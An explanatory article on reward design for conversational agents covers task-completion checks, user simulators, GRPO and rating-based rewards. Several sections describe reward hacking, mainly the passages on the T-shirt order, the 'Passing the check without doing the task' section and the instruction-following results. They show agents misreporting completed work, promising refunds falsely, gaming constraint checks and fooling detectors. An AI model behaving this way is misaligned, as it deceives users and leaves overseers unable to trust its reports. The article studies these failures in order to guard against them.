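# Reward design for conversational agents: combining task completion, user satisfaction and social appropriateness

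## What a reward is and why a conversation needs several

A conversational agent is a program that talks with a person, for example to change a flight booking, explain a maths problem, or just chat. Most now run on large language models, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers first train a model to continue text of all kinds, then to imitate examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The number is the reward, and reward design is deciding how to compute it.

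In chess, the reward comes from the rules, which rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. No such rules rank the outcomes of a conversation. Someone who writes to a shop wants to have a problem solved, to come away satisfied and to be treated decently, and a reply can achieve one of these but fail at another. Developers of large assistants therefore use several scores at once. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It lists some of the questions behind the company's rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

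### From score to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat can switch the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns a temperature into an action is the policy. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings widely. Over many trials, the actions that led to reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on in a cold room and goes off in a warm one. The designer specifies only the reward, not the right action, so any mistake in the reward ends up in the policy.

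For a conversational agent, the policy is the language model itself. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns probabilities to possible replies and samples one, so the same conversation can produce a different reply each time. Lambert points out several differences from the thermostat. Training starts from a model that already writes well, whereas the thermostat started from nothing. The reward usually goes to a whole reply rather than to each word. In the standard set-up, an episode ends after one reply, so what the user would have written next doesn't affect the score. Developers who want to train on whole conversations often add a user simulator, a second model that plays the user, and give the reward after each turn or at the end of the exchange.

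OpenAI describes a training cycle in which developers give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and reward signals rate them. An update to the model's parameters then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new responses from the slightly changed model.

Such a run needs far more ratings than people could give by hand. One common remedy is a reward model, a separate language model that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict a score that agrees with those choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives cost as the motive, since the reward model still needs some human feedback but extends it to many more replies than people have labelled. The other common remedy is a judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or compare replies. A judge needs no training on human labels,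 but its scores depend heavily on the instructions in its prompt.

Either kind of scorer makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to find them. If a reward model happens to give high marks to long apologies, the policy will drift towards long apologies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity that training tries to make larger is then, on average over prompts $x$ and replies $y$,

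$$r(x,y) - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for replies differ. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

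The coefficient varies widely between projects. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning, used 0.04. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to handle upset users and set the coefficient to 0 for the smaller model and 0.0005 for the larger, which is almost no penalty. Even a strong penalty only limits how far the policy moves, so if the reward favours the wrong replies, the policy still moves towards them.

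### Comparing replies within a group

A raw score is hard to learn from. A score of 0.6 might be excellent for a reply to a furious customer and poor for a reply to a greeting. What drives the update is the advantage, which is how much better a reply scored than expected. An older and still common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra model just to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the expectation from the replies themselves. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt (64 per question in that project), the reward scores them all, and the advantage of reply $i$ is

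$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Replies above the group's mean become more likely and replies below it less likely.

So only differences within the group count. If every reply to a prompt earns the same total, every advantage is zero, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows in a small worked case. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Likewise, two replies with equal scores get the same advantage, however different they look to a human reader.

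### Three aims and one refund

Designers of conversational agents mostly want three things from a reply: task completion, user satisfaction and social appropriateness. Task completion is whether the agent did what the user came for, as far as the rules allow, and it depends on the state of the world after the conversation. Satisfaction is what the user thinks of the exchange, so the user is the final authority on it. Social appropriateness is whether the reply suits the person, the relationship and the setting, including its tone, honesty of manner and respect for boundaries. A bystander who knows the local norms could judge it, even if the user disagrees.

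Suppose a customer demands a cash refund. Shop policy forbids cash refunds in this case but allows store credit. The agent's policy produces three replies, with the following scores between 0 and 1:

| Reply | What the agent does | Task completion | Satisfaction | Social appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Issues store credit and explains kindly | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | Warmly promises a cash refund that will never come | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
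| C | Issues store credit with a rebuke | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented. The appropriateness score covers only manner, so reply B scores very well despite its false promise; a fuller score would be lower. The satisfaction scores apply at the end of the chat, before the customer in case B notices that the money hasn't arrived.

Most people would want reply A. We can apply the GRPO formula to one column at a time, taking the standard deviation over these three replies. If task completion is the only reward, A and C each get an advantage of +0.71 and B gets −1.41. Training then makes the false promise rarer, but it reinforces the rebuke exactly as much as the kind explanation. If social appropriateness is the only reward, A and B each get +0.71 and C gets −1.41, so the rebuke becomes rarer but the false promise becomes more common.

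Satisfaction alone is the worst of the three here. It gives B the highest advantage, +1.40, because the customer wanted cash and only B seems to offer it, though that offer is a lie. A, the best reply, gets an advantage of −0.51, so training makes it less likely.

A training run by Zhu and colleagues includes a very similar case. A simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, under a policy that allows 14 days. Before training, the model repeated the rule at every turn, and the customer ended the conversation angrier than before, for a score of −0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. After training, the model asked what had gone wrong, found that the product lacked a feature the customer needed, and offered to log a request for it and apply a credit, which scored +0.38. The simulator computes the score from two running tallies, one for the customer's anger and one for willingness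 to engage, so the score does not depend on whether the credit ever reaches an account. The change looks like the step from C towards A, but a model that offered the same credit in the same words and never issued it would also have scored +0.38, and that model is much closer to B.

### Four kinds of evidence

The invented example gives the scores in a table. A real designer has to get them from evidence, and four kinds are available.

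- A goal check is a program that inspects the result, for instance by looking in the shop's database.
- Explicit feedback is an act by which a user deliberately rates a reply, such as a star or a thumb.
- An implicit signal is evidence about satisfaction from what users say or do for other reasons, such as rephrasing a question or coming back the next day.
- An automated judgement is a score from a model, either a judge or a reward model. A reward model passes on whatever its training labels contained, so it may carry annotators' preferences or users' ratings rather than any view of its own.

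The sources of evidence do not match the three aims one to one, with goal checks for task completion, users' ratings and behaviour for satisfaction, and judges for appropriateness.

Satisfaction ratings can be a poor measure of task completion, even though they are an obvious first choice for a reward. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this on customer-service conversations between language-model agents and simulated customers, where a program could verify the outcome. Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate across the whole sample. A good rating therefore carried practically no information about success, and ratings of respect and tone were no more informative.

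In one conversation from their collection, a customer asks the agent to change every pending T-shirt order. The agent fails to change one of them but reports that the changes are complete. The customer leaves satisfied, and the raters give the chat an average of 5.5 out of 7.

The study's design makes some gap likely, because the raters were told to score how the service felt and could not see the agent's actions in the database. Forty satisfying chats is also a small sample. Still, real customers are in much the same position, since they also see only the messages. Ratings from people using a model for their own purposes have the same limit, because they reflect the failures that the user has noticed. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations with satisfaction ratings and notes. Conversations without any observed failure averaged 4.54, those with a failure averaged 3.02, and the seven with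 factual errors averaged 3.57, probably because some users had only partly noticed the error.

Goal checks have the opposite weakness. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives a reward of 1 if the final database exactly matches the single expected one and the agent's messages contain all the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. In the refund example, such a check would easily distinguish A from B, but the rebuke in C would not affect the reward.

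The check may not always judge task completion correctly, either. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks. The participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a score of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement must come from people missing a failure, as with the T-shirts. Zhou and colleagues also note that an agent can solve a problem in a valid way that leaves the database different from the expected one, and that a single 0 or 1 does not distinguish a finished task from a correct refusal under shop policy. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks. The 70.6% therefore includes both human error and checking error, in unknown proportions.

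Implicit signals are ambiguous in another way. A long conversation might mean that the user is enjoying it or that the first answer was useless. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that programmers' long conversations typically followed early replies that failed to meet their needs, and that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer. A companion chatbot might well show the reverse, so a designer who rewards length has to know what it means in that product.

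Automated judgements are the most flexible source of reward, so they are the least tied to any one aim. Bodhwani and colleagues gave the same judge model two roles. As an operations supervisor, it received the full record, including the agent's database actions, and graded policy compliance and resolution first. As an ordinary shopper, it received only the visible messages and graded how the chat felt. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among those the supervisor version rated highly and 32.7% among those the shopper version rated highly. Across all the shopper version's scores, a successful chat outranked a failed one about half the time. Changing the instructions and the evidence turned a rough measure of task completion into a measure of something close to satisfaction.

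Designers combine scores because no single one covers everything they want, and sometimes because one score creates a problem that another has to limit. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both reasons with a customer-service agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The agent's reward starts with a simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, a score that already combines whether the problem was solvable, whether it was solved and how the customer feels. A judge then scores every turn 0, 0.5 or 1 against principles such as empathy, sound dialogue logic and compliance with company rules. Finally, the designers subtract a penalty for costly actions such as compensation, because an agent can please customers by handing out money, and Gao and colleagues count a resolution bought that way as a false success.

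## Scoring whether the task was completed

### A bonus for success and a charge for each turn

Task completion is one of the oldest rewards for conversational agents. Early telephone systems had narrow jobs, so a program could check whether a call had succeeded. One such system was NJFun, built by AT&T Labs around 2000 to suggest things to do in New Jersey. A caller gave an activity, a place and a time of day, and the system searched a database for matches. At certain points in the call, the learned policy chose between ready-made options, such as asking an open or a narrow question, and confirming the speech recogniser's output or accepting it unconfirmed. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) gave a call a reward of 1 if the system searched for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise.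 The share of calls that met this standard rose from 52% under the exploratory policy used for training to 64% under the learned one.

NJFun's reward took no account of how long a call lasted. Many later systems added a charge for each turn. For a call of $T$ turns, a typical version was

$$R = 20\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - T$$

With a bonus of 20 for success and a penalty of 1 per turn, a call that succeeds in 6 turns scores 14, one that succeeds in 12 turns scores 8, and one that fails after 12 turns scores −12. The ratio of bonus to penalty also determines how persistent the agent should be. Asking one more question lowers the score by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. With a bonus of 100, the threshold would be 1 percentage point. Designers usually set this ratio by hand, although PARADISE, a framework from 1997,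 could estimate such weights from callers' satisfaction ratings.

### Checking the result

The way to check whether a language-model agent succeeded depends on what the agent produces. A customer-service agent changes a database, and τ-bench compares the result with the expected database. A coding agent writes code, which a program can check with unit tests, each testing whether a small piece of the code produces the right output for a given input.

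The tests need checking before they are used for scoring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Some of the software tasks come from real changes to code repositories. Their tests must fail on the code before the change, pass on the code after it, and catch damage to features that already worked. In other tasks, the model must rebuild a feature that an agent removed from a working repository. The tests for these must fail without the feature and pass once the original code is restored. In Beam's competitive programming tasks, a solution earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

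Some tasks produce text that no simple program can grade. A designer can then write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one, and must decide whether to reward each criterion separately or only the full set. Suppose a shop's agent has to confirm a customer's identity, issue a credit and state when it will arrive. If the agent skips the identity check but does the rest, scoring per criterion gives it two thirds of the reward. All-or-nothing scoring gives it no reward, which is closer to what the shop wants.

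Counting a reply as successful only if it meets every criterion makes success much rarer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report that a small model, Qwen3-4B, met 70% of the individual criteria on a rubric-based test but had an overall pass rate of only 31%. With this rule, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of replies that each miss at least one criterion, because they all score 0. Reflection AI dealt with the same problem by removing tasks on which all or nearly all attempts earned the same reward, whether 0 or 1.

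### When the goal is unknown

These checks all require a written record of what the user wants. This is easy to get in an experiment, where the researcher assigns the task, but real callers don't write down their goals before they start. Callers who are asked afterwards whether they succeeded give inconsistent answers.

In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks to predict whether a call had succeeded without knowing the user's goal, using features from each turn in sequence. The training calls came from a simulated user whose goal the researchers knew, so every call had a correct label. The best network then supplied the reward while a policy learned from real people. That policy did at least as well as one trained with a reward that required knowing the task. But such a network learns what success looks like only from simulated calls, so it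 may not distinguish a caller who politely accepts the wrong restaurant from a satisfied one.

Language models make it possible to score task completion more directly. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a model read real chats and summarised what each user had wanted. A simulated user then pursued that goal in a new conversation with an assistant, which had to find out the goal by talking to the user. Judges who could see the goal scored the result. If the summary misstates what the original user wanted, the judges score the conversation against the wrong goal.

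### Giving credit to early turns

A success score comes at the end of a conversation, but the reply that decided the outcome may have come much earlier. Scoring each reply as soon as it appears doesn't solve this, because a clarifying question completes nothing by itself and so earns no credit. Training on such scores encourages an assistant to guess what the user means instead of asking.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by what tends to follow it. Suppose the model has written reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, after a conversation history $t_j^h$. The model and a user simulator then continue the conversation several times from that point. The simulator is a language model (GPT-4o-mini) that plays a person with a goal $g$, with instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. A scoring function $R^*$ grades each extended conversation, and the average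 is the reward for the reply:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t_j^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_j^f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t_j^f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation through the reply, and $t_j^f$ is one possible continuation. Wu and colleagues call this the multiturn-aware reward. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so they sample three continuations of at most two further turns each.

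The scoring function adds three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(\mathrm{Extract}(t),\, y_g) \;-\; \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] \;+\; R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first part extracts the final answer from the conversation and compares it with a reference solution $y_g$, for example by running tests on code. The second is a length penalty, developed from the older per-turn penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty per token. The third is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for interactivity, or how well the assistant engages with the user and asks about what matters.

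The three parts have equal weight, so in a coding task a failed program with perfect interactivity scores the same as a working program with no interactivity, if the conversations are equally long. The length penalty is capped at 1. With the value of $\lambda$ used for code and maths, a conversation reaches that cap at 2,000 tokens, and further tokens add no penalty.

Scoring later turns as well as the immediate reply can change which reply ranks higher. Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes the function immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. A second reply asks which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply because it looks complete. A test of the code gives both replies 0, since the first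 program is wrong and the second reply contains no program. The second reply wins clearly only when the score covers the next two or three turns, because by then its questions have led to a correct program.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way on three kinds of task. The comparison below includes the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained during the simulations on pairs of better and worse replies. BLEU measures document quality by word overlap with a target article. All scores run from 0 to 100.

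| Model | Document overlap | Code passing tests | Maths correct | Interactivity (documents / code / maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the best baseline, is an average of relative gains. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the training partly rewarded it. The judge's instructions also give high marks for asking relevant questions, so the interactivity score alone is weak evidence that users were better off.

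The test with people is more informative. The researchers recruited 201 participants online, and each wrote a document with one of the three assistants in at least eight turns. Satisfaction rose by 17.6% with the trained model, and participants finished 10.4% sooner than with the untrained one. Participants took longer with the prompted model than with the untrained one, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions.

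The trained model could also ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

Other researchers have tried to credit the right turns with fewer resources. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which an agent works with a simulated user, for instance to book a trip or guess what the user is thinking of. Fixed rules track progress and give small rewards along the way. Training collapsed with the obvious method of giving each turn the reward it earned. Most turns earned 0, including the questions that narrowed down the answer.

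Giving every turn in a conversation the same credit and taking more care over the score for the whole conversation improved results. The best version multiplied the reward at turn $j$ by $\gamma^{j-1}$, with $\gamma$ at most 1, so that early progress counted for more. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average result from 0.508 with a plain sum to 0.565. Changing how credit was divided between turns made less difference, with results from 0.534 to 0.565. Like the old per-turn penalty, the discount favors early progress, but a conversation that achieves nothing scores 0 regardless of its length.

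Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, keep a single final score $R$ and learn how to divide it. They train a second language model so that its probabilities predict which conversations end well. For each turn, they compare the probability this model gives to the agent's words with the probability from a frozen reference model. The logarithm of that ratio, added up over the turn and scaled, gives $\mathcal{R}^k$, an estimate of how much turn $k$ helped. The turn then receives

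$$\tilde{R}^k = R \cdot \frac{\exp(\mathcal{R}^k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{R}^j/\eta)}$$

A small $\eta$ gives nearly all the credit to one turn, while a large $\eta$ divides it evenly. With GRPO, giving the final score to every turn produced 26.4% accuracy in maths tutoring, and this method (ITPO) raised it to 31.1%. In simulated medical consultations, ITPO raised the diagnosis score from 66.4 to 71.7. Asking an ordinary judge to divide the credit worked almost as well in maths, at 30.6%, but lowered the medical score to 63.1.

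The learned division also partly matches human judgment. Three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of their 64 labels, while random choices would match about 16.

### How far to trust simulated users

CollabLLM, UserRL and ITPO all use simulated users for training and for most of their tests. If the simulator behaves unlike real people, the agent may learn to succeed only with the simulator.

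Suh and colleagues tested this by training the same small assistant against different simulators, with everything else unchanged. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, much like the one in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 participants to write something with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

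The assistant trained against the role-playing simulator beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no measurable improvement, while the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time. Yet the first assistant's training had raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator. With the fine-tuned simulator, the rise was smaller, from 60.9 to 72.9. Testing an assistant against a simulator not used in its training therefore gives some warning of an inflated score, though even that test overstated the benefit to people.

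On a benchmark of real users' tasks, increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%. But replacing the role-playing simulator with larger and newer models made no significant difference, perhaps because they write more fluently without acting more like users.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Wu and colleagues, whose participants preferred an assistant trained with role-play. Suh and colleagues followed the same study design but used a smaller assistant and a reward that came entirely from judges. CollabLLM's reward also compared the outcome with a reference solution, which may have kept training closer to something users value. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here varies the reward and the simulator together. The choice of simulator made no significant difference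 on maths and coding tasks, which usually have a correct answer. The study didn't cover agents that use tools, such as those in customer service.

A simulator can also fail by omitting information the agent needs. If a simulated customer doesn't mention that the refund must go to a different card, the agent fails the check because of something it couldn't have known. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) count a simulated conversation as valid only if it avoids basic faults such as copying out the instructions, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the user's requirements, and has user messages that at least one of three detectors classifies as written by a person.

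The simulator UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of the tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. General-purpose models did worse than either simulator because they stayed on task but sounded artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, conveyed 80% of the requirements but passed as human only 10% of the time. When the detector used in its reward stayed fixed, UserLM-2.0 learned within 75 training steps to fool it with much longer messages and fewer turns, so the researchers had to keep retraining the detector during training.

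Even with the improved simulator, the share of valid conversations fell from 91% for tasks with one requirement to 12.6% for tasks with seven. In the seven-requirement tasks, the simulator conveyed 79% of the requirements on average, so an agent could lose its reward for missing a requirement it was never given.

However, a simulator's validity doesn't directly measure how useful it is for training. The earlier simulator that scored 14.1%, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, still produced an assistant that people preferred. A simulator may only need to expose the assistant to realistic behaviour some of the time. Real users can also be easier to work with than simulated ones. When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulator with people in a guessing game, their 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, because people gave helpful hints where the simulator mostly answered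 yes or no.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A realistic user doesn't help if the final check accepts the wrong result. Reflection AI filtered several million candidate tasks for Beam down to nearly one million, and many of the filters look for ways to earn the reward without completing the task. The filters apply to maths, science, software and command-line tasks, but conversational agents face similar problems.

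A model that guesses right gets the same reward as one that works out the answer, so training can teach it to guess. To prevent this, the company removed maths and science questions with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, and those whose answer was very common across the collection, such as 0 or 1. The same problem arises when a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable, because an agent that says yes without reading the fare rules will sometimes be right and earn the reward.

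Other tasks pass when the agent does nothing. For command-line tasks, the company ran an empty script five times and required a reward of 0 each time. A script with the reference solution had to earn 1 in all five attempts. This check is harder to apply to customer service, where the right outcome is sometimes a refusal. If the customer has no right to a refund, the expected database is the unchanged one, and an agent that never replies will match it. Removing all such tasks would leave the agent with no practice in refusing. It is better to check the agent's messages as well, for example to see whether they explain the refusal.

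These tests catch only the faults that their designers thought of, so Reflection AI also had an agent attack the command-line tasks. The agent received a list of known tricks and tried to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The company discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. During training, a judge also examined software solutions that had passed their tests and gave 0 to any that passed by cheating.

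The check can also be correct but cover too little of the request. Many developers train models to follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The reward is the share of these constraints that the reply meets, and the program does not check whether the reply answers the question. Yoon and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A panel of judges gave the model's answer to a request without added constraints 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also demanded exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2.

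Training on such a reward makes the problem worse. Across five model set-ups, the share of constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The drop was largest, at 2.05 points, where the model had previously failed the check and now passed it, so much of the apparent progress in following instructions came with worse answers. In the smallest model, the average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

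The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't solve the problem well. In that smallest model, when the penalty was strong enough to restore the original quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, CALIF, that needs no judge. It measures how probable the starting model would consider the reply if the user had made the request without any constraints. For example, a bare list of numbers is an improbable answer to a request for an explanation. But rewarding high probability alone fails because repeated phrases are very predictable. When the researchers tried it, replies grew to 1,677 tokens on average and quality fell to 1.91.

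So CALIF rewards a range of probabilities. Let $\ell$ be the reply's average log-probability per token. Before training, the starting model answers the request once with the constraints and once without them, and the log-probabilities of these two answers give the limits $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0$ is no greater than $\ell_1$, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

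where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints met and $\alpha$ is a bonus of 0.1. An improbable reply can still earn the ordinary reward but loses the bonus, and a suspiciously predictable one earns nothing.

With this reward, the share of constraints satisfied rose to 34.6% and average quality stayed at 4.59. The gain in constraints satisfied was less than half of that from ordinary training. Probability is still only a proxy for answer quality. It relies on the starting model answering the plain request well, and a fluent but false reply could easily fall inside the rewarded range.

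### How the user was treated

Better checks bring the reward closer to the result the user asked for, but they don't assess how the agent achieved it. In the medical consultations that Wang and colleagues used, the task score depends on the diagnosis and the recommendation, so a simulated doctor who interrupts the patient and delivers bad news coldly can still earn a full score. The persuasion environment in UserRL defines success as a change in the user's attitude. An agent that changes someone's mind with an invented statistic therefore completes the task as fully as one that uses an honest argument.

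## Ratings and reactions that users give on purpose

Users know whether an agent listened to them or interrupted, and the simplest way to bring this knowledge into the reward is to ask for it. Chat products put buttons next to each reply, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart, and some telephone systems asked callers a question at the end of the call.

A designer can use a user's rating directly as the reward, with 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. But users never see most of the replies an agent generates during training, so designers usually train a reward model to predict the rating a user would give.

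### Asking only when unsure

Researchers on early systems could ask every caller for a rating because they paid people to call. On a telephone line for restaurant information in Cambridge, paid testers answered one question after each call: "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) wanted to ask this question less often. Real callers are often unwilling to stay on the line for a survey, and even paid testers gave unreliable answers, because some forgot part of their assigned task and reported success anyway, and others answered carelessly.

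Their system learned to predict the answer and asked only when it was unsure. After each call, a neural network compressed the conversation into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and estimates its own uncertainty, then gave the probability $p$ that the caller would report success. The system asked the question if

$$1-\lambda \le p \le \lambda$$

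The threshold $\lambda$ started at 1, so the system initially asked after every call. Over the first 50 calls, $\lambda$ fell to 0.85, and from then on the system asked only when $p$ was between 0.15 and 0.85. The system used each answer as the reward for that call and as a new training example. Without an answer, it used the prediction to decide whether to add the bonus of 20 for success, and it still subtracted the usual 1 per turn. The model also allowed for noise in the answers, so one careless rating could not outweigh many similar calls.

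Su and colleagues trained three policies this way on 850 calls each. The system asked for a rating in 454 of the 2,550 calls (18%). Between calls 500 and 850, testers reported success in 90.9% of calls, compared with 87.1% for policies that treated every tester's rating as accurate. The policies trained with fewer ratings did better, probably because their training allowed for noise in the ratings.

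Testers also judged the 2,096 calls for which the system relied on its own prediction. They considered 204 of these calls failures, but the reward model identified only about half of them, so roughly 100 failed calls earned the success bonus. As the policy improved, most calls succeeded, and the reward model assigned high confidence to calls for which the system should have requested feedback.

### Who presses the button

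Users of modern assistants decide whether to give a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, write that often less than a few percent of interactions receive any explicit feedback. People rate when a reply delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong.

The effect on the average can be very large. Suppose a share $q$ of replies is satisfactory and dissatisfied users are $k$ times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The share of positive ratings is then

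$$\frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, but the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users. The 83% is itself the output of a correction method, so it does not independently confirm the system's true quality.

One correction sorts conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of traffic rather than its share of ratings. On a public dataset with simulated ratings, the plain average was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best corrected estimate by 4 to 13. But the correction needs outside information about how often thumbs up arrive and how heavily thumbs down outnumber them. Without that information, the error was still 22 to 33 points, because the same counts could come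 from a good system whose satisfied users rarely leave ratings or a worse system whose satisfied users leave them often.

A wrong average matters less for training than for reporting, since training compares replies to the same prompt. If every reply had the same $k$, the better reply would still come out ahead. The trouble starts when some replies attract reactions more readily than others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this problem for signals such as copying a reply, and adds that the absence of a reaction doesn't imply dislike. Both points apply to a heart button. If people give hearts only to replies they like, then

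$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user likes the reply}) \times P(\text{user presses the heart} \mid \text{likes it})$$

A reward model trained on heart reactions learns the probability that a user likes a reply multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it presses the heart button. A policy can therefore raise its score by writing replies that people like more, or by writing the kind of reply that people tend to press the button for, even if they like it no more than others.

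### Predicting hearts at Meta

Meta ran the fullest published test of such a reward, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The test used reactions from people chatting with Meta AI, the company's general assistant. A user can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Hearts are explicit feedback because users choose them deliberately to rate a reply, although the paper calls them implicit because Meta collects them passively from ordinary use.

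Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts because their meaning is clear, even 0.1% is a lot of data at Meta's scale, and they correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. After controlling for how much each person used the assistant on the first day, they found that an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The same increase in thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds.

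This link is modest. Raising the odds by 8% would move a 50% chance of coming back to about 52%. The increase of 10 percentage points, or one more heart in every ten messages, is also 100 times the average rate of 0.1%. People who already like the assistant may both give hearts and return, in which case earning more hearts would not bring anyone back.

The training set had one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label $s$, which was 1 if the reply received a heart and 0 otherwise. A random million would have included only about a thousand hearts, so the researchers oversampled them until they made up 10%. They then took Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and replaced its text output with a single number $p$, the predicted probability of a heart. Training reduced the loss

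$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

which is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The paper calls the resulting reward model P[Love].

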